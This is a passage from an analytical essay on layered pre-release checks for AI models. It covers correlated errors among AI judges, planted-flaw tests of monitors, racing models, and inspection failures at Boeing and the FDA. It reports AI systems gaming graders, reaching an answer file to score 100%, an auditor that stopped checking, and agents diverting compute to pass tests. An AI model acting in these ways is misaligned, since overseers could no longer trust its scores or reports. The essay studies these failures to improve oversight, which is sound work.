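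Wahi's results also show why the cheap gates can't replace the expensive one. The AI grader had approved all six changes that the third gate reversed, including one that cut a system's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The grader could read the new instructions but couldn't predict how the system would behave when it followed them.

### When AI checks AI

AI graders make layers cheap to add, but an added layer may catch few errors that the others missed. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence. In their model, people check a task only if checking costs less than they are willing to spend. AI checkers become cheaper as computing power grows, so more work counts as verified. If the checker fails in the same ways as the AI that did the work, it misses that AI's errors, and the share of verified work can look stable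 while quality falls. The argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how much the errors of real AI systems overlap.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to pick the better of two answers, using 400 pairs for which the researchers had trusted labels. The models were right about 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they always occurred together.

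If the errors were independent, a second model would get about 92% of the first one's mistakes right. At a correlation of 0.56, it gets only about 40% of them right. Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The formula doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

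Buying the second judge from another company may not help much. In the same tests, the average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between judges from Google alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more overlap between models from the same developer, but also between models that were more accurate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much evidence as two independent votes, and that using more than five judges added almost no benefit.

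*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheaper, specialised judges and general-purpose language models often made mistakes on the same cases, so running one before the other helped little.

Mixing strong and weak models provided more independent evidence but didn't always produce better decisions. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of smaller models that anyone can download. Six frontier judges counted as about 1.9 independent ones, and adding five small models raised this to 3.8. But the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while the mixed panel of 11 reached 91.5%. The mixed panel did better on a second set of questions, about safety.

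In the three-layer example, replacing the people in layer B with an AI checker that finds only 20% of what A missed would raise the share of flawed models that ship from 1% to 1.6%. If the developer instead kept B and added the AI checker as a fourth layer that caught 20% of what the other three missed, the share would fall to 0.8%. A cheap AI check can therefore be worth adding even when it would be a poor replacement for an existing check.

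Overlap can also get worse when a system learns from its checker. Wahi describes an AI optimiser that found which phrases a grader rewarded and put them into every answer. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding problems in contracts. Wahi's remedy is to let a failed mechanical check overrule the AI grader's approval, but never the reverse.

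An AI checker may also stop checking. When Agarwal and colleagues trained their solver and auditor on programming problems, either could decline to act. Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor declined 99.7% of the time by the middle of training, although about 60% of the solver's answers were still wrong at the end. The solver had improved somewhat, and the rewards gave the auditor too little incentive to keep checking. An auditor can therefore check less because of the layer before it, just as A's staff may check less because of the layer after them.

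Adjusting the rewards during training kept this from happening. The solver gave fewer wrong answers partly because it learned to decline tasks it was likely to fail. When the researchers made it attempt those tasks, 86% of its answers were wrong, compared with 58% across all tasks. On a separate set of programming problems, the solver gave fewer wrong answers than the alternatives but also solved fewer problems than one of them. These results come from single training runs of a small model, and programming is unusually easy to check because a computer can run the code.

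### Planting flaws to test the checker

Planted flaws can show whether a checker who reports no problems has looked for them. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, shows how an employer can make monitors responsible for how well they monitor. An earlier version, Rahman (2010), uses the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. Bob has no reason to count if he gets the same wage whatever he reports, and if he gets a bonus for reporting a shortage, he can report one without counting.

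Ann's solution is to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a shortage, and on the others only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which answer will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

Rahman's formula sets each reward at the cost of Bob's effort divided by the chance of that kind of night. If counting takes Bob $50 worth of effort and Ann takes money on 10% of nights, she pays him $500 for correctly reporting a shortage and about $56 for correctly reporting none. If he guesses, he earns an average of $50 whichever answer he gives. If he counts, he earns an average of $100 but spends $50 worth of effort, which leaves him with the same $50, so slightly higher pay makes counting the better choice. If Ann tests him less often, by taking money on only 1% of nights, the reward for correctly reporting a shortage has to rise to $5,000,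 much as penalties have to rise when audits are rarer.

Airport security in the United States uses a version of this method. Testers add images of bombs to X-ray screens and try to smuggle weapons past the inspectors. An AI developer could similarly weaken a safeguard in a copy of a model, or train the copy to behave dangerously when it sees a secret phrase, then put the copy through the usual checks.

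Planted flaws can also reveal shared blind spots. If a developer sends 50 of them through A and B separately, and A misses 20, the developer can see whether B caught about ten of those 20 or only about four. Collecting 20 misses from real flaws would take about 500 releases, because A misses a real flaw in 4% of models in the example. At the pace Gomez and colleagues estimated, that is about 150 years.

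*JuryProbe* (2026) applies this idea to panels of AI judges that assess factual claims without looking anything up. It plants errors in the claims and looks for the ones that the judges miss together. If this shows a high risk that the judges will agree on a false claim, the system sends the panel's approvals to another check that consults evidence.

Wahi plants test questions that no honest system can answer as the marking scheme demands, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. The idea came from a test that mistakenly required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a serious legal violation. Some AI systems passed it because they had found a file with the expected answers. They scored 100% on the whole set of tests, but 68.1% when they could no longer reach the file.

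Planted flaws represent only the problems somebody thought to plant, and if they are easier to find than real ones, they make the checker look better than it is. Rahman notes that the method also fails if somebody tells the checker where the tests are. Agarwal and colleagues propose a complementary method, in which an expensive judge reviews a random share of the answers the auditor let through. This method uses real errors and can expose an auditor staying silent to save effort.

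### Are middle layers the easiest to cut?

One explanation for cuts to middle layers is that their contribution is the hardest to see. The three-layer example only partly supports this. B's catches are easy to count, and B makes 20 to C's ten. A manager who judged the layers by their catches would keep B and cut C, although each prevents the same number of flawed models from shipping.

The harm from cutting B is harder to see. Without B, C catches 20 flawed models instead of ten, so the last layer appears to be working better. No one notices the ten additional flawed models that ship until something goes wrong. Cutting C would do just as much harm, but there would be no later check before release whose higher count could obscure it.

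Serious flaws are also too rare for a short record to prove much. Over ten major releases, or about three years, B has an 82% chance of catching nothing even if it works as described. For C the chance is 90%, so the last layer can seem even less useful than the middle one. The 100 test cases triggered none of Wahi's safeguards. Wahi compares them to insurance against uncommon but costly events.

A check can get worse during a period when it detects nothing. In the theoretical model in *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020), people lose confidence in a monitor who detects nothing. They become more willing to break the rules, and the monitor has less reason to maintain the ability to catch them.

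*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that average measures of independence between AI judges can miss the value of a check that helps in only a small, identifiable group of cases. For example, a biology review that changes the decision on one model in 50 could look redundant by such a measure.

A layer may add value that its catches don't show. When Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards, the auditor caught fewer bugs than under a simpler scheme, largely because the solver submitted fewer bad programs. A developer that counted only catches would have concluded that the auditor was becoming less useful.

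Nobody seems to have tested directly whether poor visibility leads companies to cut middle layers. Cost could also explain the cuts. Dropping a cheap automated test saves little, and somebody has to make the final decision to release, so cutting the specialist work between them often saves the most. Tests with planted flaws could help separate the two explanations. If a developer cut a layer soon after such a test showed that it caught flaws the other layers missed, poor visibility would be an unlikely reason.

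## When competition makes it pay to skip a layer

A developer that cares only about its own profit will skip a check that costs it more than it saves. The cost is the evaluator's fee plus the delay cost. The saving is the part of the avoided harm that the developer would have borne itself, plus any penalty it could expect for skipping. The developer therefore skips the check if

F + nD > s × r × H + Z

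F is the fee, n is the number of days the check delays the release, and D is the cost of each day's delay. H is the harm a flaw would cause, r is the reduction in the chance of shipping it, s is the developer's share of the harm, and Z is the expected penalty.

Layer B in the three-layer example lowers the chance of shipping a serious flaw by one percentage point. Suppose the flaw would cause $5 billion of harm, and the developer would bear 20% of it through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. B's fee is $4 million, and it delays the release by 14 days, which costs the developer $1 million a day. Without a penalty for skipping, B costs the developer $18 million and saves it 20% × 1% × $5 billion, or $10 million, so the developer skips it.

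B is worth $50 million to society. Even if the full $18 million is a loss to society, B leaves people $32 million better off. Part of the $18 million may not be a loss, because customers who leave a delayed developer can buy from its rival, though customers who wait lose something too.

If someone else paid the fee, the developer would still skip the check, because the delay alone would cost it $14 million. Funding evaluations through a donor or a pooled fund could therefore make evaluators more independent but still leave developers with a reason to skip them. The developer would keep B if the check took six days or less, or if the expected penalty for skipping it were more than $8 million.

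Instead of omitting B, the developer could shorten it or run it after release. Suppose a four-day version costs $1.5 million and finds 60% of what the full check would find. Or suppose the developer runs the full check after release and fixes any flaw in time to prevent half the harm.

| Version of B | Cost to the developer | Saving to the developer | Net gain to the developer | Harm avoided, for everyone |
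|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, before release | $18 million | $10 million | –$8 million | $50 million |
| Four days, before release | $5.5 million | $6 million | $0.5 million | $30 million |
| Full, after release | $4 million | $5 million | $1 million | $25 million |
| Omitted | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

On these figures, the developer does best by running the whole check too late, and it can truthfully report that it ran B. Competition may therefore lead developers to shorten or delay checks more often than skip them, and outsiders have more trouble noticing short or late checks than missing ones.

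### How the rival's choice changes the answer

The cost of delay depends on what competitors do. Each day of delay costs the developer $1 million because customers may switch to a rival that releases its model on schedule. Suppose each day costs only $0.3 million if the rival also stops to run B. The check then costs $8.2 million, less than the $10 million it saves, so the developer keeps it.

If the rival is in the same position, there are two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone. In one, both developers keep B, and in the other, both skip it. Both would be better off if both kept B, but a developer that starts running B while its rival skips it loses $8 million.

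The $0.3 million figure has to include whatever the developer could gain by launching while its rival waits. If a two-week head start earns as much as a two-week lag loses, the delay costs $1 million a day whatever the rival does, and both developers skip B. Both keep B only if launching first is worth less than about $0.43 million a day. That is more plausible when customers know the rival's model is coming and are willing to wait two weeks to compare.

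A developer often has to decide before it knows what its rival will do. If p is the chance that the rival keeps B, the expected cost of the check is $18 million minus p × $9.8 million, and the developer keeps B only if p is at least 82%. If there are four rivals that decide independently, and the delay cost is low only if all four wait, the developer must be about 95% sure of each. Trust is harder to build among many competitors, especially if none can see whether the others have done their checks.

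### Why races reduce precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

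Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to the others, where e measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the best level of safety is easy to work out. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

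s = μ / (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, every team takes full precautions. Adding teams reduces safety because a team that is unlikely to win has little to lose by making its own victory dangerous. When μ is 2, the formulas for other cases give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
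| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams reduces the danger in every case. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can increase the danger. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity. It can therefore take every precaution if its lead is large, but gives up most of them if a rival is close.

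The model leaves out much of how AI developers interact. It has a single race with a single winner, and only the winner's safety matters. Real developers release new systems every few months, and systems from several developers can cause harm at the same time.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people across a wide range of mental tasks. The companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

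When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race to AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for the winner. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race. In an invented example, a company that stays out faces a 30% chance of a catastrophe that would cost it $100 billion, an expected loss of $30 billion. Joining raises the risk to 32% but also gives the company a one-in-five chance of a $20 billion prize if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss falls to about $29.3 billion, so it joins, even though its expected result if it wins is a loss of $18.4 billion.

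In *The Suicide Region*, Tan uses a similar argument to explain why the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe.

Extra resources always speed up AGI in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, but they can also make it safer if there are few companies. A company that can credibly commit to moving carefully may lead its rivals to slow down too. This may be why some AI companies ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

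### How much comes from the prize for being first

Under the skipping condition, either of two changes would make the developer keep B without a penalty. If the developer bore all of the harm, B would save it $50 million, more than the $18 million B costs. If being late cost only $0.3 million a day, B would cost $8.2 million, less than the $10 million it already saves the developer. It is therefore hard to say how much of the problem comes from harm to outsiders and how much from the race.

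In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three developers moving from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the developers race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that serves their joint interests, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1%.

Removing the prize for arriving first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk. But this share depends on which cause Gan removes first, because a developer that ignores most of the harm also responds more strongly to the prize. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the starting risk is 25%.

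These percentages illustrate a scenario and don't measure real companies. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, then made the contest for the prize strong enough to reproduce the assumed speed. The prize therefore has to account for any of that speed that the other forces in the model don't produce.

Gan's model also shows why adding safety work may not change the race. If every developer had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, still far above the level under the common rule. An audit can find flaws without slowing developers down, but they then gain as much from speed as before, and so have as much reason to skip any other check that delays a release.

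A strong first-mover advantage can also lead companies to release earlier. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) assumes that two companies' models improve with time and that the first company to release wins more than half of the market. Each company releases as soon as going first is worth as much as waiting for the best moment and going second. If the first company gets 60% of the market, this happens when its model reaches two thirds of its greatest value, after allowing for the cost of waiting. If it gets 80%, this happens when the model reaches only a quarter of that value.

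Market shares in Qi's model depend only on who releases first, so a developer that releases later never wins customers back with a better AI system. If customers do switch to better systems, a developer loses less by releasing two weeks late and has less reason to rush.

### When rivals can sustain restraint

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that continuously adjust their speed and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below the companies' top speed of 1. There is no danger until one company's capabilities exceed what safety knowledge can handle. Both companies then risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

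The companies can race at top speed or "pace", Fudenberg and Koh's term for staying level with safety knowledge. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace, but they may lose everything. The "effective hazard" expresses the changing danger of a race as a single constant rate, so that it can be compared with the extra growth.

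The table uses an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | Range in the example | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; the companies can't sustain pacing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing; racing at all times is no longer stable |

In the middle range, both companies would prefer pacing if they start level with safety knowledge, but slowing down alone doesn't pay. Likewise, when both keeping B and both skipping it are stable outcomes, both companies would prefer to keep it, but neither gains by keeping it alone. The loss from slowing down alone can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that temporarily slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too.

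The upper limit is higher because a company that slows down alone gives up the growth from its own progress while its rival keeps advancing. Restraint becomes easier if safety research moves faster, if the danger is greater or if the companies care more about the future. But even in the top range, a leader far beyond the safety threshold may keep racing, because waiting for safety knowledge to catch up would take too long.

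The companies in this model know how dangerous racing is, but real developers learn this partly from their checks. A developer that underestimates the danger may race when a better-informed one would slow down, and skipping checks makes it less likely to discover its mistake.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that see each other's new models only after a lag. If safety knowledge advances at half the top speed, a company that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. At moderate levels of danger, companies keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. An embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the lag by reporting a developer's internal progress, which gives rivals a reason to value its work too.

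This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. In their model, each team chooses its precautions once, so a team that learns of a close rival can only react by cutting its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company can also punish the other for speeding up, and that threat helps keep both slow. So evidence that a developer has completed its checks is likely to help more than news of how close its next model is.

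### An experiment with paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited volunteers online and paired them, with each person playing a company. Each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, starting after the fifth, for an average of nine rounds.

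Each player earned 1 unit in a round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end also won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could lose everything. The chance of that rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

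The table gives a player's expected earnings under three fixed patterns of play, calculated from these rules, and the share of people's choices from the second round on that were Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 56.4% |

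At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe earn far less than two who always choose Safe. But if one player always chooses Unsafe, the other still earns slightly more by always choosing Unsafe than by always choosing Safe. At a maximum risk of 10%, two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so choosing Unsafe is not particularly reckless at that level.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers later added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe more often than the other two groups.

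The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the analysis they had planned beforehand, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall, the ratio was only about 1.3 and could have been due to chance. Some of the apparent reaction to a rival may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

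The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a one-step lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one analysis. The effect was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out players' first choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again if they were ahead.

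Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. When the risk was low, players who always chose Unsafe did best. At intermediate risk, players did better by starting with Unsafe and then copying their rival, and at high risk by starting with Safe and then copying. This fits the idea that restraint depends on what others do, but the researchers chose the strategies after seeing how people had played.

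The volunteers bore the whole risk of a setback, while an AI developer can leave much of the harm to others and so has more reason to cut corners. But the volunteers played for a few pounds over about nine rounds, with no employees, customers or regulators to answer to. The experiment suggests that personal risk alone may not stop a race, but it is weak evidence of how often companies would skip a real check.

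### The case that customers reward checking

A developer may also earn more by keeping a check. A bank or hospital might refuse to buy a model without an outside evaluation, and an insurer might charge a careful developer less. In the original example, B becomes worthwhile if it brings in another $8 million of profit, which a few large contracts could supply. Armstrong and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh, leave out such rewards, so they may overstate the pressure to skip checks.

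How much customers will pay for a check depends on whom it protects. A programming tool that deletes its users' files will soon lose those users. If the developer bore 80% of the harm from such a flaw, check B would save it $40 million, and it would keep B even if its rival skipped it. But a customer who wants help with spreadsheets gains little from a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. Competing developers will therefore probably keep reliability tests more often than tests for rare harm to outsiders.

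Even for reliability, customers can reward only the checking they can see, and a shortened evaluation may look much like a full one.

Prices could discourage bad behaviour in a less obvious way. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies whose AI agents divide computing power between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the underlying problem. The agents value both their score on that task and the company's profit, perhaps because profit pays for their computing power.

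When agents everywhere neglect useful work, companies need fewer employees to work alongside the agents, and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so the agents have more reason to return to it. But neglect also raises the risk of a loss that hits all companies at once. Such a loss would reduce profits but not the agents' scores, so a higher risk gives the agents less reason to do useful work.

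The same mechanism can weaken the benefit of verification. If all companies spend more on checking their agents, the agents do more useful work, companies want more employees, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly undoes the improvement. So spending more on verification alone does not necessarily make people better off. Pinter finds that a small, coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can make people better off, because it reduces the risk of a common loss without reducing useful production.

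Pinter's result shows that the value of a check can change when everyone adopts it. The result concerns companies that use AI agents, so it doesn't show that a developer's tests before release are wasted. In the example with two developers, the value of B changes in the opposite direction, because B costs each developer less when both keep it.

To gauge the amounts involved, Pinter asked several AI models for plausible figures. Their 12 sets of central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of computing power and that the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The low rate of diversion comes largely from the answers themselves, and two of the 36 other scenarios the models supplied imply chances of loss of about 68% and 83%. These figures are a poor basis for relying on prices to keep AI agents honest.

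Pinter suggests that companies could also discipline AI providers by switching away from models that are more prone to diversion. That would work only if some providers' models were noticeably less prone to it than others.

### What predicts that a developer will skip

The skipping condition expresses the general worry about competition in measurable quantities. Each row of the table changes only one figure in the original example, except the last, which uses the lower delay cost when both developers keep B.

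| Quantity | The developer keeps B if it is | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Days the check holds up the release | 6 or fewer | Start and finish dates of the evaluation and the other launch work |
| Delay cost per day | $0.43 million or less | Sales lost after a rival's launch |
| Developer's share of the harm | 36% or more | Contracts, insurance and past legal settlements |
| Reduction in the chance of shipping the flaw | 1.8 percentage points or more | Tests with planted flaws |
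| Chance that the rival also keeps B | 82% or more | Verified records of the rival's checks |

The number of days should be the easiest to measure. It counts only the time the check adds to the schedule, so an evaluation that runs alongside other work may take a month without causing any delay. At the pace of releases that Gomez and colleagues estimated, a 14-day delay takes up about an eighth of the time before the next major model. If releases come faster, a fixed two-week delay takes up a larger share of a model's time at the frontier.

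The cost of delay is harder to measure because developers rarely publish daily sales, and a new model can attract investors and staff as well as customers. An outsider could instead check whether developers spend fewer hours testing before launches that closely follow a rival's release than before other launches. If competition leads developers to skip checks, testing should be shorter when a rival has just moved ahead or is about to. The comparison would have to separate major models from small updates, which need less testing and are quicker to release.

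The 82% threshold implies that cuts should come in clusters. Once one developer visibly drops a check, its rivals have less reason to expect others to keep it and may soon drop it too. Developers might also abandon a test at about the same time because it no longer reveals anything. Tests with planted flaws could help distinguish between these explanations.

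## Inspection shortfalls in aviation, medicines, food and accounting

Competition gives companies a reason to skip checks, but checks also lapse without competitive pressure, because inspectors resign, budgets fall short, or agencies send inspectors to the wrong places. Aviation, medicines, food and accounting have long public records of such failures, detailed enough to distinguish the causes.

### The employees who certified the 737 MAX

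An airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part, so it delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. At Boeing, for example, the company pays these employees to check their colleagues' designs on the FAA's behalf. Delegation saves taxpayers money and uses the people who know the aircraft best. Flying became very safe under this system.

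The Boeing 737 MAX exposed a weakness in aircraft certification. Airbus launched a more efficient version of its A320 in December 2010, and Boeing responded the next year by putting new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737, according to *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020). The FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending an existing certificate, so Boeing didn't have to prove the whole design again.

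The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation" among the main factors that the House committee identified. Conflicted representation means that the people who acted for the FAA also worked for Boeing.

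The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which Democratic staff wrote, gives examples from Boeing. The company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots. Southwest first ordered 150 aircraft, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $150 million. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the responding employees who represented the FAA perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, the MAX's automated flight-control software, in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

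Boeing therefore limited the FAA's review of the aircraft but did not avoid it. The agency lacked important facts, and some of the people it relied on felt unable to speak freely.

Boeing's managers probably underestimated the danger, rather than judging it accurately and accepting it. Regulators in the United States grounded the MAX for 20 months, and common estimates put Boeing's direct losses at about $20 billion. To a company expecting a loss of that size, even a check that cost $150 million would have been worth buying if it lowered the chance of disaster by 0.75 percentage points. A larger penalty does little to deter people who don't expect to incur it, but an independent reviewer with full information might have changed the managers' minds.

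### The missing bolts of January 2024

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, according to *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, the final report by the NTSB, the US government's independent accident investigator. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. The four bolts that should have stopped it from sliding upwards were missing.

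Workers at Boeing's factory opened the door plug during production, but nobody made the record that Boeing required for the removal. According to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, no technician who specialised in these plugs was working when somebody closed it, and no quality inspector examined the result because there was no record.

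The inspection depended on paperwork from the people whose work it was supposed to check. A hold point like those in nuclear construction would have required an inspector's approval just before the cabin wall went back on, whether or not anyone had filled in the form.

The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* attributes the accident to Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight. The investigators also criticised the FAA for not making Boeing correct repeated problems with its removal records. They did not name competition as the cause. Pressure to build aircraft quickly may have encouraged shortcuts, but a company with no rival could have made the same mistakes.

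The FAA responded by limiting Boeing's production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month, a cap it kept until October 2025. The cap made poor checking immediately expensive, because Boeing couldn't increase its sales until it satisfied the regulator. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the FAA said it had "fundamentally changed how it oversees Boeing", and the two were meeting weekly.

### Food inspections that don't take place

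The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees nearly 80% of the country's food, and taxpayers pay for almost all of this work. A 2011 law requires the FDA to inspect about 17,000 high-risk American facilities at least once every three years, and about 58,000 others at least once every five. It missed these targets every year from 2018 to 2023, according to *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, a January 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

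In 2019, the FDA missed about 7% of the high-risk facilities due for inspection. During the pandemic, that share rose to 40% in 2020 and 49% in 2021, while the share for other facilities reached nearly 74%. Missed facilities carried over to the next year, so the backlog outlasted the travel restrictions.

The FDA has never come close to its target of 19,200 foreign facility inspections a year. It averaged 917 from 2018 to 2023, with a high of 1,727 in 2019. At about $38,700 per inspection, meeting the target would cost roughly $743 million a year. That is 62% of what the FDA spent on all its food and cosmetics work in 2023, according to funding figures in the GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities* (February 2026).

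FDA officials call the target unrealistic. In May 2023 they calculated that 4,695 foreign inspections a year, costing about $182 million, would be the best number alongside the agency's other safety work. They didn't send the analysis to Congress, and they base their plans on what existing staff can manage instead. They planned 1,008 inspections for 2024. Neither the target they call unrealistic nor the one based on staffing shows how many inspections would keep food safe.

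The FDA attributes its inspection shortfall mainly to a shortage of inspectors. In July 2024 it had 432 food investigators, 90% of the number it was allowed to employ. Nearly a quarter of them were eligible to retire, and a new one takes about two years to train. Emergencies also take investigators away from routine visits, so an outbreak at one factory can delay inspections at others.

The FDA's official totals overstate how many domestic food inspections it completes. The agency counts a visit towards its targets even if the facility is closed that day or has gone out of business. From 2018 to 2023, it counted an average of 8,353 domestic inspections a year, but nearly one in three was an attempt of this kind, and it completed fewer than 6,000 a year. These attempts help the FDA remove defunct businesses from its list, and some are unavoidable when visits are unannounced, but they don't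 make food safer.

The FDA also follows up slowly on the problems it finds. *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), says that inspectors found significant violations in 1% to 2% of facilities each year, and that the FDA did not carry out timely follow-up inspections for most of them. The number of significant violations found has been falling, which could mean cleaner factories or less thorough inspections, and the inspector general asked the FDA to find out why. The FDA agreed to all four of the inspector general's recommendations but has not yet carried out any of them.

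A stomach illness outbreak in 2026 drew attention to the shortfall in foreign food inspections. Perrone (2026), in *'The agency just can't achieve what is required'*, reports that the FDA linked the parasite cyclospora to lettuce from a Mexican farm that its inspectors had last visited in 2019. Inspectors returned about a month after the recall. Foreign food inspections had fallen by 17% in fiscal 2025, to 1,140. CBS News' *Farm linked to cyclosporiasis outbreak hadn't been inspected in 7 years* (2026) gives a lower count of just under 1,000. The Trump administration's job cuts spared inspectors but eliminated more than half of the staff who booked their travel, so inspectors now arrange most of their own flights and hotels.

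An earlier inspection might not have prevented the outbreak. A farm that passes in 2023 can still send out contaminated lettuce in 2026, and the Mexican authorities said they had found no positive samples there. FDA officials also point out that inspections are only one layer, along with checks on importers and tests at the border. But ProPublica notes that border checks are often cursory and can't show whether a foreign plant cleans its equipment properly. In this outbreak, the FDA had to retract a faulty positive result from a border sample.

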